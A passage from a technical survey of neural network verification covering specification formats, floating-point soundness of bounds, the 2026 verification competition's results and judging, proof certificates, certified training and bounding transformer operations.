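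For each problem, DNNV adds one ReLU per inequality in the clause. The ReLU outputs 0 if the inequality is true and a positive number if it is false. A final neuron adds these outputs, so the sum is 0 only when the whole clause is true, which is a violation. To rule this out, the verifier must prove that the sum is always positive. Linear bounds again produce a weighted combination of the inequalities, because each ReLU's linear lower bound multiplies its input by a slope.

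Shriver and colleagues give the example of a clothing classifier that must not score "pullover" lower than "sneaker" when it classifies an image as a coat. This rule is equivalent to an "or" because it holds when either the image is not classified as a coat or the pullover score is at least as high as the sneaker score. With ten classes, a violation must satisfy nine inequalities that make "coat" the top score and one that puts "sneaker" above "pullover", so DNNV creates one problem with ten added ReLUs.

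The construction counts equality as satisfying an inequality. To express a strict inequality, such as f1 < 0, DNNV moves the limit to the next lower number the computer can represent. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge that this step does not work for real numbers, which have no next lower value.

DNNV also simplifies networks and translates file formats. Together, these features raised the number of workable pairings between 13 verifiers and 19 benchmarks from 68 to 166, out of 223 that might be possible.

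Rewriting a violation as separate clauses can produce a very large number of problems. Suppose a detector has ten boxes, and a box succeeds only if its confidence is high enough and its class is correct. In a violation, every box fails at least one of its two conditions. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to choose one failed condition per box, and each choice is a clause. With 845 boxes, there would be 2^845 clauses. Maximum and minimum layers avoid this growth because they add only a few neurons per box.

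Agate, a verifier that Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, also avoids separate problems. According to Shriver's description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, it transforms the network and the specification into a single model that expresses all the subproblems. It then attacks this model while trying in parallel to prove the property with interval arithmetic and input splitting. Interval arithmetic doesn't track the connection between f1 = x and f2 = −x, so this pair would need a split at x = 0, whereas a linear bound would need no split.

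Agate came last of the 13 tools, but this is weak evidence against its encoding because the tool was an early implementation and a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

### How specification files write the violation

Competition files specify properties in the VNN-LIB format and refer to a network stored separately in the standard ONNX format. The files describe violations as an "or" of clauses, so "and" and "or" are swapped relative to the property. The table gives four examples, leaving out ties. The aircraft networks score five manoeuvres and recommend the one with the lowest score.

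| Property | What must be true at every input | Violation in the file |
|---|---|---|
| A digit keeps its class | nine comparisons, joined by "and" | nine clauses with one inequality each |
| Never advise "clear of conflict" | at least one of four other scores is lower | one clause with four inequalities |
| Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | one of these two scores is the lowest | three clauses with two inequalities each |
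| If "coat", then "pullover" is not below "sneaker" | at least one of ten comparisons | one clause with ten inequalities |

Each clause is a separate problem. The difficulty that f1 and f2 illustrate arises only in clauses with several inequalities.

Early descriptions of the format were ambiguous about what "or" meant. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, use it to join several safe zones, any of which the output may occupy, whereas in the competition it joins several ways to violate the property. Version 1.0 had no formal semantics to determine which meaning was correct.

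*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) supplies one. A query is now the question of whether some input makes all of the file's assertions true at once. The new version keeps "and" and "or" from the old one, but a formal grammar specifies how they can be nested. Roy and colleagues have also formalised the standard in the proof assistant Agda.

Version 2.0 is more expressive mainly because a condition can refer to more things. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input array and one output array, while version 2.0 allows several of each, as well as conditions on hidden layers. A file can declare that two networks are the same, which is useful for properties such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output", or that they share a structure but have different weights, as before and after retraining. A verifier can then reuse what it has proved about one network when it analyses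 the other. Previously, users had to merge such networks into one before verification. Files also declare number types, including one that lets the verifier calculate as if the network used real numbers.

Every benchmark in the 2026 main track had a version 2.0 specification, and four in the extended track had only that version. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could read most of the version 2.0 files and used the older files when a new one contained a construct they could not parse.

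### Using all the inequalities in a clause

Within a clause, a verifier can bound each objective separately and discard a subproblem as soon as one bound is at least 0. With branch and bound, the objective that meets this condition can differ between subproblems, as in the split at x = 0. Bounds below 0 are also useful, because a violation must satisfy every inequality in the clause.

Zhou and colleagues' Clip-and-Verify method lets α,β-CROWN use a failed linear bound to shrink the input box. Applying this step to both objectives of the second pair proves the "or" without a split.

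On the whole range, the ReLUs' upper lines give

f1 ≥ −1 − 2x and f2 ≥ −1 + 2x.

A violation needs f1 < 0, so x must be above −1/2, and f2 < 0, so x must be below 1/2. On this smaller range the upper lines are closer to the ReLUs, and the bounds become

f1 ≥ −2x and f2 ≥ 2x.

A violation would now need x to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. Neither objective could have ruled out a violation alone, because f1 is negative for x above 0.25 and f2 is negative for x below −0.25.

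Splitting can be faster than shrinking. If the factor 4 in both functions were 400, each round would remove only 1/200 from each end of the range. The proof would then take 200 rounds, while one split at x = 0 would still be enough.

Other tools use output constraints in similar ways. CORA, which came sixth in 2026, repeatedly encloses the set of inputs that could violate the specification and continues with that smaller set. auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's linear bounds, includes INVPROP, a method that uses output constraints to tighten bounds.

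## Whether a computed bound of zero or more is a proof

The induction proving that linear bounds are sound assumes exact arithmetic, but verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. Single precision (32-bit) keeps 24 digits and double precision (64-bit) keeps 53. Rounding can therefore make a verifier return lb = 0 when the exact bound is slightly negative. Verifiers also contain bugs, which can cause much larger errors.

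### A bound of exactly zero

α-CROWN's best bound for the example network is exactly 0, at α = 2/3, and every other slope gives a negative bound. Since 2/3 has no finite binary expansion, a floating-point program cannot store it. Every slope that it can store gives a true bound slightly below 0.

The computed bound may still be 0 or more. Suppose a computer rounds every number to three decimal places. It stores α as 0.667 and evaluates

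lb = 0.5α − 1/3 − |α − 2/3|

as 0.334 − 0.333 − 0 = 0.001, which looks like a proof. The exact bound for α = 0.667 is about −0.00017. With α = 0.666, the same computer gets 0.333 − 0.333 − 0.001 = −0.001 and has to answer "unknown". In double precision, this formula gives exactly 0 at the stored slope, while the exact value is about −5.6 × 10^−17.

Rounding can also make a relaxation invalid. The upper line for x4 is (z + 4)/3, and double precision stores 1/3 as a slightly smaller number. With the stored slope, the line passes about 10^−16 below the ReLU's output at z = 2.

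These errors are harmless here because the true minimum of f is 0.5. They can matter when the true minimum is just below 0, or when a network magnifies them. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, so (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0, while (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives 1. Later layers can multiply that difference by any factor.

Constraint-based verifiers have the same weakness. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) warns that a linear programming solver that uses floating-point arithmetic may find a system infeasible when it has a solution. The verifier would then report a false proof.

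### Rounding outward

The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In backward substitution, the program replaces each coefficient with a small interval and rounds the final minimum down. The computed lb then cannot exceed the exact value.

On the three-decimal computer with α = 0.667, outward rounding puts both 0.5α and 1/3 between 0.333 and 0.334, and |α − 2/3| between 0 and 0.001. The bound is therefore 0.333 − 0.334 − 0.001 = −0.002, which is valid but no longer proves x5 ≤ 0. A verifier can still prove it by splitting x4, which gives bounds of 1 and 0.5, large enough to stay above 0 after rounding.

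Outward rounding also takes more computation, because the program must track both ends of an interval for each coefficient. Fast matrix routines normally round to the nearest number, which may be why some tools limit their guarantees to certain hardware. In the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness on a CPU and uses a GPU for large networks. It ran on a GPU machine in the 2026 competition, so the guarantee may not cover all of its results there. The description of α,β-CROWN, which can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, includes no claim of floating-point soundness.

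### The deployed network rounds too

Even a perfectly rounded bound applies to the network as an exact mathematical function, but users run the network as a floating-point program. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact function and practically sound if they hold for the program.

Szász and colleagues prove that outward-rounded interval arithmetic contains a deployed program's output for a sum if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the program. If the program may add the numbers in any order, the interval can miss a possible output. This can happen in practice because parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't solve the problem, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the lowest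 result is NP-hard. DeepPoly, CROWN and DeepZ have the same limitation because they reduce to forms of interval arithmetic on a plain sum of constants.

Two studies from 2021 had already caused verifiers to report false properties as proven. Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. Zombori and colleagues built a network that triggers numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver.

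Szász and colleagues instead exploited differences between deployment environments. They took a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to be robust and added hidden components that respond to the precision or order of the arithmetic. The altered networks classify 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. On a GPU with the same software, one network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch size increased from one image to ten.

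They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. "Found" in the table means the verifier did not report the network as robust on any of these images. MIPVerify is the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. RefinePoly and RefineZono add a mixed-integer solver to DeepPoly and DeepZ, respectively.

| Verifier | Precision trigger | Easy order trigger | Harder order trigger | Hardest order trigger | Zombori and colleagues' network |
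|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN (64-bit, CPU and GPU), GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
| β-CROWN (32-bit) | missed | found | missed | missed | not tested |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| RefinePoly | missed | found | found | missed | missed |
| RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed | solver error |

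The network with the easy trigger also misbehaves in exact arithmetic, so a theoretically sound verifier has to find the problem. The networks with the two harder order triggers behave well in exact arithmetic. Verifiers that reported them as robust were therefore correct about the exact function, but not about every program that computes it. No environment in the experiments activated the hardest trigger, though a different order of addition would. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the harder trigger to luck, such as intervals that happened to be wider.

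The failure of 32-bit β-CROWN on the precision test seems more basic. The test network violates the property in 64-bit arithmetic and, by design, in exact arithmetic, so the verifier's answer was also wrong about the exact function.

These results require someone to tamper with the network, and ordinary networks may not contain such components. However, Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 that produced misclassified inputs merely by reordering operations. Verifying in exact arithmetic helps only if the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding and order of operations in deployment and making the verifier use the same ones. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on rounding error, but they do not offer a practically sound verifier.

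If the deployed value of f is known never to differ from the exact value by more than e, then a valid bound of lb ≥ e proves that the deployed value is never negative. The altered networks make e so large that this test would correctly fail.

One could also verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 such problems, with 900 seconds for each. About 11% of the results were correct, 3% were incorrect, and the rest were inconclusive. Ten of the 225 incorrect verdicts were false claims of safety, and the others were false alarms.

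### Testing verifiers with planted answers

Verifiers are also large programs. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer write in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and that bugs are inevitable.

Comparing tools' results doesn't reliably expose bugs. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. Comparison didn't reveal the error at the time because no other tool had found a counterexample to any of the problems.

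*SoundnessBench* closes this gap with planted counterexamples. It also includes ordinary problems, so that a verifier's developers cannot assume every claim of proof is wrong. The benchmark covers fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

The 2026 competition included a version with 60 problems. SuperSimple's attack found no violations in them, which suggests that the counterexamples were well hidden. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, proved 14 properties, found 45 violations and gave one incorrect result. Without the penalty for that result, it would have placed first on the benchmark. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results.

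Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester created SAT ReLU, another 2026 benchmark, by generating 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables and translating each into a network with one hidden layer. The network violates the property being checked exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the correct answers are known in advance. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly.

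The 2026 results on the vision transformer benchmark again show why known answers are useful. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and Vibecheck 111. On CIFAR-100, ACT reported only 35 proofs and α,β-CROWN 127. Nobody produced a counterexample to ACT's claims on the vision transformer benchmark, so it received full points. The claims may all be true, because the benchmark's creators had removed problems for which an attack found a violation. They warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers, and ACT did not enter SoundnessBench.

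ACT includes a test for unsound bounds, which Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui published in 2026. It runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether the resulting values lie within the computed bounds. Suppose a bug made the computed range for the input to x4 start at −3 instead of −4. Running the example network at (−1, −2) gives x4 an input of −4, which exposes the bug even if the final verdict is right. The test can still miss errors because it checks only the sampled inputs.

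When two verifiers disagree, a developer can run the network on the reported counterexample to see which one is wrong. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) uses this check while shrinking a network that triggers a verifier bug, to give the developer a smaller case to study.

### How the 2026 competition judged counterexamples

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted an input as a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. If the true minimum of f is 0.00005, a verifier that proves f ≥ 0 is right, but another tool could submit the input where f reaches that minimum and have it accepted as a violation.

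Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026, which requires the input to lie exactly in the region. The organisers then run the network on a CPU in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full and refutes any "unsat" result from another tool. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers cannot use the counterexample to penalise another tool. They acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on it.

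Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect in the main track.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Benchmarks with most of them |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
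| ACT | 10 | shifted digit images (7), aircraft networks (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

Besides any false proofs, these numbers include cases where a tool correctly reported a violation but gave no valid counterexample. Such cases probably make up nearly all of Agate's total, because the bug in its counterexamples meant that none of its reported violations were accepted. The totals for the other tools do not separate the two kinds of error.

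The counts can also include false proofs, because the organisers penalise an "unsat" only when some tool supplies a valid counterexample. On the image generators, they credited SobolBox with nine "unsat" results, one more than any other tool, although its method never proves a bound. For future competitions, the organisers plan to explore using known answers as ground truth where these exist.

### Verifying parts of the verifier

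Some researchers prove that the bounding rules are correct. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a language for writing such rules and a program that checks them automatically. To test the program, the developers inserted bugs into existing rules, such as replacing a plus with a minus or a lower bound with an upper one. The program detected unsound rules for every type of network operation, usually within a second for the basic ones. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) proves that a rule that passes such a check is sound for every network within the check's size limits. The proof covers the rule's mathematics, but a verifier's code may still implement the rule incorrectly.

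Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, verified the part of a tool called VERAPAK that divides the input region. A mistake there could leave some inputs unchecked. They modelled the algorithm in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved that it terminates and divides regions correctly. The proof assumes that the separate program that bounds each piece is sound.

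The Dafny model uses exact real numbers, but VERAPAK's Python code uses floating-point numbers, and rounding could leave gaps in the inputs it checks. For example, if a computer that keeps three decimal places cuts the range from 0 to 1 into three pieces of width 0.333, the last piece ends at 0.999 and the inputs above it go unchecked. Davis and colleagues therefore also test the Python code on many generated inputs, which makes such gaps less likely but does not rule them out.

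### What a certificate contains

A verifier can avoid the need for trust in its code by supplying a certificate, a record that a much simpler program can check. For the bound f ≥ 0 in the example network, the certificate can consist of four multipliers:

1/3 × (x3 ≥ 0)

2/3 × (x3 ≥ −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1)

1 × (x4 ≤ (x1 + x2)/3 + 1)

2/3 × (x1 ≤ 1)

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives x3 − x4 ≥ −(2/3)x1 − 1/3. The fourth line makes the right-hand side at least −1, so f = x3 − x4 + 1 is at least 0.

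The checker needs only multiplication and addition, and it does not matter how the verifier found the multipliers. The 2/3 in the second line is α-CROWN's best slope. If the verifier supplied 0.667 instead, with 0.333 in the first line, a checker that uses exact fractions would compute a slightly negative bound and reject the certificate.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses certificates of this kind for Marabou. The certificates rely on a version of Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a system of linear constraints has no solution, some set of multipliers combines the constraints into an obvious contradiction. A linear programming solver can produce these multipliers as it runs.

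The third line of the example also depends on the range of the input to x4, so a full certificate must justify that range. Marabou's certificates record a lemma for each bound that the verifier derives from a ReLU. For example, if y = ReLU(z) and y is at most 5, then z is also at most 5. Each lemma contains the old bound, the new bound and the multipliers that prove the old one.

If the verifier split neurons, the certificate is a tree. The stricter property f ≥ 0.25 needs one split, on x4, so its tree has two leaves, each with its own multipliers. In the leaf where x4 is on, the checker adds x3 ≥ −0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, 1.5 times x1 ≤ 1, and 0.5 times x2 ≤ 2 to get f ≥ 0.5. The checker must also confirm that the two branches are the on and off cases of the same ReLU, so that they cover every input.

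*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method. If rounding makes the verifier wrongly declare a leaf infeasible, the check of that leaf fails and the user gets a warning. The certificates can be very large, because the tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If every true property had a certificate of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

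### Size, speed and coverage

Much of a certificate may be unnecessary, because the verifier stores every lemma it derives. Isac and colleagues' 2025 method starts from the contradiction in each leaf, finds the bounds it uses, and keeps only the lemmas those bounds depend on. In their small worked example, the verifier derived two lemmas, but only one was used in the contradiction. On their benchmarks, the best version of the method made certificates 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

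The checker must also be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) wrote a checker with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language that includes a theorem prover. It was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker but took less than 40 minutes on every aircraft-network certificate they tried. They had proved only some of the mathematics behind it at that time, but *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) reports a full proof that its checks are correct. An accepted certificate still applies only to the exact function, so it does not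 address the deployment problems that Szász and colleagues found.

Certificates do not yet cover many of the techniques that make verifiers fast. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note that a verifier has to switch off some of its optimisations to produce a certificate, and that existing certificate-producing verifiers cannot replace a network with a smaller abstract one. They propose a two-part certificate. One part proves the property for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's outputs cover those of the original. The smaller network comes from CORA, which merges neurons with similar ranges and adds an interval to the next layer to account for the error. Elboher and colleagues expect shorter certificates but have not yet measured them.

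The 2026 competition did not require certificates for "unsat" results. Its organisers call such a requirement a longer-term goal.

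## Larger networks: training for tight bounds, and transformers

Even a correctly computed bound tends to get looser as the input region grows and as the network gets wider and deeper.

If a ReLU neuron's input z lies between −r and r, the neuron outputs 0 at z = 0, but the upper line allows r/2. Doubling the size of the region roughly doubles r and therefore this error. It can also make stable neurons unstable, so the total error may more than double.

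A wider layer introduces more errors, and they cannot cancel because backward substitution uses the less favourable line for every neuron. If 50 neurons with r = 1 each have a coefficient of −0.1, their upper lines can lower the bound by as much as 2.5.

Errors in the bounds grow with depth. For example, a layer without ReLUs might compute (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Applying the same layer again gives back x1 and x2, so the true ranges are again −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2, because it treats the two intermediate values as independent. After 20 layers it gives −1,024 to 1,024. Backward substitution avoids this error by collecting terms, but each ReLU it relaxes widens the ranges in later layers, and wider ranges cause larger errors there.

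Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Rewriting the bounds for a layer of 100,000 neurons in terms of another layer of the same size can take 10 billion coefficients, or 40 gigabytes in single precision. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard implementations must keep these coefficients on one GPU, and they instead split the work across several GPUs using techniques from training large models. This allows larger networks but does not tighten their bounds.

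### Putting the bound into the training loss

Two networks of the same size can have very different bounds, as Wong and Kolter found when they trained a digit classifier to raise its lower bound. Certified training develops this idea by including the lower bound in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

For a classifier with margins m1, m2 and so on over the wrong classes, the usual loss is

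log(1 + e^(−m1) + e^(−m2) + …).

Certified training replaces each margin in the loss with its lower bound over the whole region. With one wrong class, a lower bound of −1 gives a loss of 1.31, and a lower bound of 2 gives 0.13. The loss rises as the margin shrinks, so this "verified loss" is at least as high as the loss at any input in the region.

Training has to recompute the bounds every time the weights change, so speed matters. Interval arithmetic takes only about twice as much computation as running the network, with one pass for the middle of each range and one for its width. Gowal and colleagues used it for training in 2018 under the name interval bound propagation (IBP). *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that the best current methods still use intervals, perhaps surprisingly given how loose the bounds are. One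 likely reason is that training can change the network until even a loose bound is good enough.

The example network shows how such a change can make outputs less accurate. The true minimum of f is 0.5, so the property already holds, but the interval bound of −1 is too loose to prove it. Raising the constant in f from 1 to 2 lifts the interval bound to 0, which proves the property. It also raises the output by 1 at every input, including those where the old output was accurate.

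Using the full verified loss from the start makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues increased the radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the training data. Meanwhile they shifted from the ordinary loss to the verified loss by lowering a weight κ from 1 to 0:

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × verified loss.

CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, computes the ranges of hidden neurons with intervals and uses backward substitution only for the final margins. As training proceeds, it gradually switches to intervals for the margins too. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the training schedule with better starting weights, an extra term in the loss, and batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers.

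Newer methods also use attacks. SABR (2023) attacks the network and then computes interval bounds for a small box around the input that the attack finds. These bounds do not cover the whole region, but training does not need them to, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. MTL-IBP (2024) mixes two losses directly:

w × verified loss + (1 − w) × loss on the attacked input.

The true worst-case loss lies between the attack loss and the verified loss, so it equals a weighted average of the two, with some weight w between 0 and 1 on the verified loss. Developers don't know this weight in advance, so they tune w by experiment. If the attack loss is 0.2 and the verified loss is 2, then w = 0.1 gives a combined loss of 0.38.

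### Accuracy, certified accuracy and timeouts

The six image classifiers used in the competition's certified-training benchmark show what recent methods achieve. Ladner and colleagues report results for each classifier on 10,000 test images. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved, within 1,000 seconds, that the classification stays correct for every change within the allowed radius. At a radius of 2/255, each colour value may change by up to two of its 255 steps. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers.

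| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

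The network may be robust on some of the images that timed out, so the true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62% in the first row, and between 60.28% and 74.61% in the second. The wide network might be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Attacks can lower the upper ends of such intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports the share of images that withstand AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, alongside certified accuracy.

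Training for tight bounds greatly reduces standard accuracy. Networks with ordinary training routinely classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The CNN-7 trained for a radius of 2/255 correctly classifies about 84% of unmodified images, and the one trained for 8/255 correctly classifies about 57%.

Kaulen and colleagues examined this trade-off by trying 300 combinations of training settings per method on each benchmark. They kept the combinations that no other beat on both standard and certified accuracy. At small radii, SABR did best when standard accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP gave the highest certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the original IBP and CROWN-IBP were still among the best methods and all four gave broadly similar results, so progress at this radius has been slight since 2018.

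Some of the apparent progress at small radii came from poor tuning of the older methods. With better settings, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was nearly 6% higher than the best published result. Kaulen and colleagues also found that choosing settings on the test images, a common practice, makes results look better than they are. On CIFAR-10, every method did worse when they chose the settings on separate images. The networks in the table come from the same software library, so their accuracies may be slightly too high for the same reason.

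Long verification times added little to the comparison between methods. Cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change the set of best settings, but it reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours. Kaulen and colleagues argue that certified training should aim for networks that can be verified with little compute, instead of relying on ever longer searches to verify a few more images.

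### Bounds for curves and products

The networks in the table use ReLUs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use exponentials, divisions and products of two values that both depend on the input. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses CROWN for softmax and LayerNorm, two standard parts of a transformer, because linear arithmetic cannot encode them exactly. CROWN's backward substitution only needs a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each operation.

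A curve can be bounded by a tangent and a chord, the line through the curve's endpoints, as in CROWN and DeepPoly. Between z = 0 and z = 2, the sigmoid lies above its chord, about 0.19z + 0.5, and below its tangent at z = 1, about 0.20z + 0.54. For e^s with s between 0 and 1, the tangent at s = 0.5 gives the lower bound 1.64s + 0.82, and the chord gives the upper bound 1.72s + 1. The coefficients in these last two bounds are rounded so that both remain valid.

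A product of two variables needs planes instead of lines. Suppose q lies between qL and qU, and k between kL and kU. Neither q − qL nor k − kL is ever negative, so their product is not negative either. Multiplying it out gives a lower plane, L1:

qk ≥ kL·q + qL·k − qL·kL.

The same argument for qU − q and kU − k gives another, L2:

qk ≥ kU·q + qU·k − qU·kU.

Pairing q − qL with kU − k, or qU − q with k − kL, gives two upper planes.

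For example, let q lie between 0 and 2 and k between 1 and 3, and let f = qk − q. Interval arithmetic puts qk between 0 and 6 and gives f ≥ −2. L1 becomes qk ≥ q, so f ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. L2 becomes qk ≥ 3q + 2k − 6, so f ≥ 2q + 2k − 6. The right side can be as low as −4, so a badly chosen plane can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic.

Sometimes averaging the two planes gives a better bound than either plane alone. Let q and k both equal an input x between −1 and 1, and let f = qk + 1. L1 gives f ≥ −2x and L2 gives f ≥ 2x, so each alone only shows that f ≥ −2. Their average gives f ≥ 0, which is closer to the true minimum of 1.

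Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, find such combinations with the same construction that joins two objectives in an "or". They write the larger of the two planes as L1 + ReLU(L2 − L1), and the ReLU's lower line of slope α turns this into

(1 − α)L1 + αL2.

The verifier can then optimise α as α-CROWN does. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also interpolate between known bounds in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. They report that their method's advantage over earlier methods grows with depth.

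The error of L1 is (q − qL)(k − kL), so halving both ranges cuts its largest value to a quarter, while the error of a ReLU's upper line only halves. The error for products therefore changes faster with the size of the region than the error for ReLUs.

### Softmax and general computation graphs

Attention is the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key to get a list of scores. Softmax then turns each score s into a weight by dividing e^s by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for that token is the weighted average of the value vectors.

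Bounding each weight separately ignores that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two scores both lie between 0 and 1, and the corresponding values are 3 and 1. Each weight lies between 0.269 and 0.731, so bounding them separately gives a lower bound on the average of 0.269 × 3 + 0.269 × 1 = 1.08, using weights that add up to only 0.54. The true minimum is 0.269 × 3 + 0.731 × 1 = 1.54.

For fixed values, a program can compute this minimum exactly. Raising the score of a value below the average lowers the average, and so does reducing the score of a value above it. At the minimum, values below the average therefore have their highest possible scores, and values above it have their lowest. After sorting the values, the program only has to try the few points where these two groups could divide. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) uses an exact minimum of this kind in a CROWN bound on the margin.

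LayerNorm is hard to bound tightly because it divides by the standard deviation of a vector, and the bounds on a quotient become very loose if the divisor can be close to zero. Some verification studies avoid it. Liu and colleagues use transformers that leave out this division, and the vision transformers in the competition use batch normalisation instead, which becomes a fixed linear operation after training.

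The auto_LiRPA library combines such bounds automatically by running backward substitution on a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries a value. If a value feeds several later operations, the library adds the coefficients from all of them. This lets it handle the residual connections in transformers, which add a layer's input to its output. Ladner and colleagues repeat the developers' list of supported structures, which includes convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks.

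The procedure also works on graphs that aren't neural networks. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a general solver for nonlinear optimisation, which solved 421 of 505 test problems within 180 seconds each, compared with 401 for Gurobi. Breaking a formula into basic operations can lose precision, so *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), which deals with networks that control physical systems, encloses a nonlinear function of several variables between two planes and passes these to the linear-bound procedure as one node.

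### Whole transformers with small changes to the input

In 2020, Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to transformers that classify text, using L1 for every product of a query and a key. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues used a new form of zonotope instead. Researchers in this line of work usually try to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same when a word's embedding, the vector that represents it, moves by a small amount.

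Liu and colleagues certified whole classifiers in this sense. Their ten models classify film or business reviews as positive or negative. Eight have between one and six layers, and the other two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. They allowed one word's embedding to change by a total of up to ε across its coordinates, and used binary search to find the largest ε that each method could certify. They ran 140 tasks per model.

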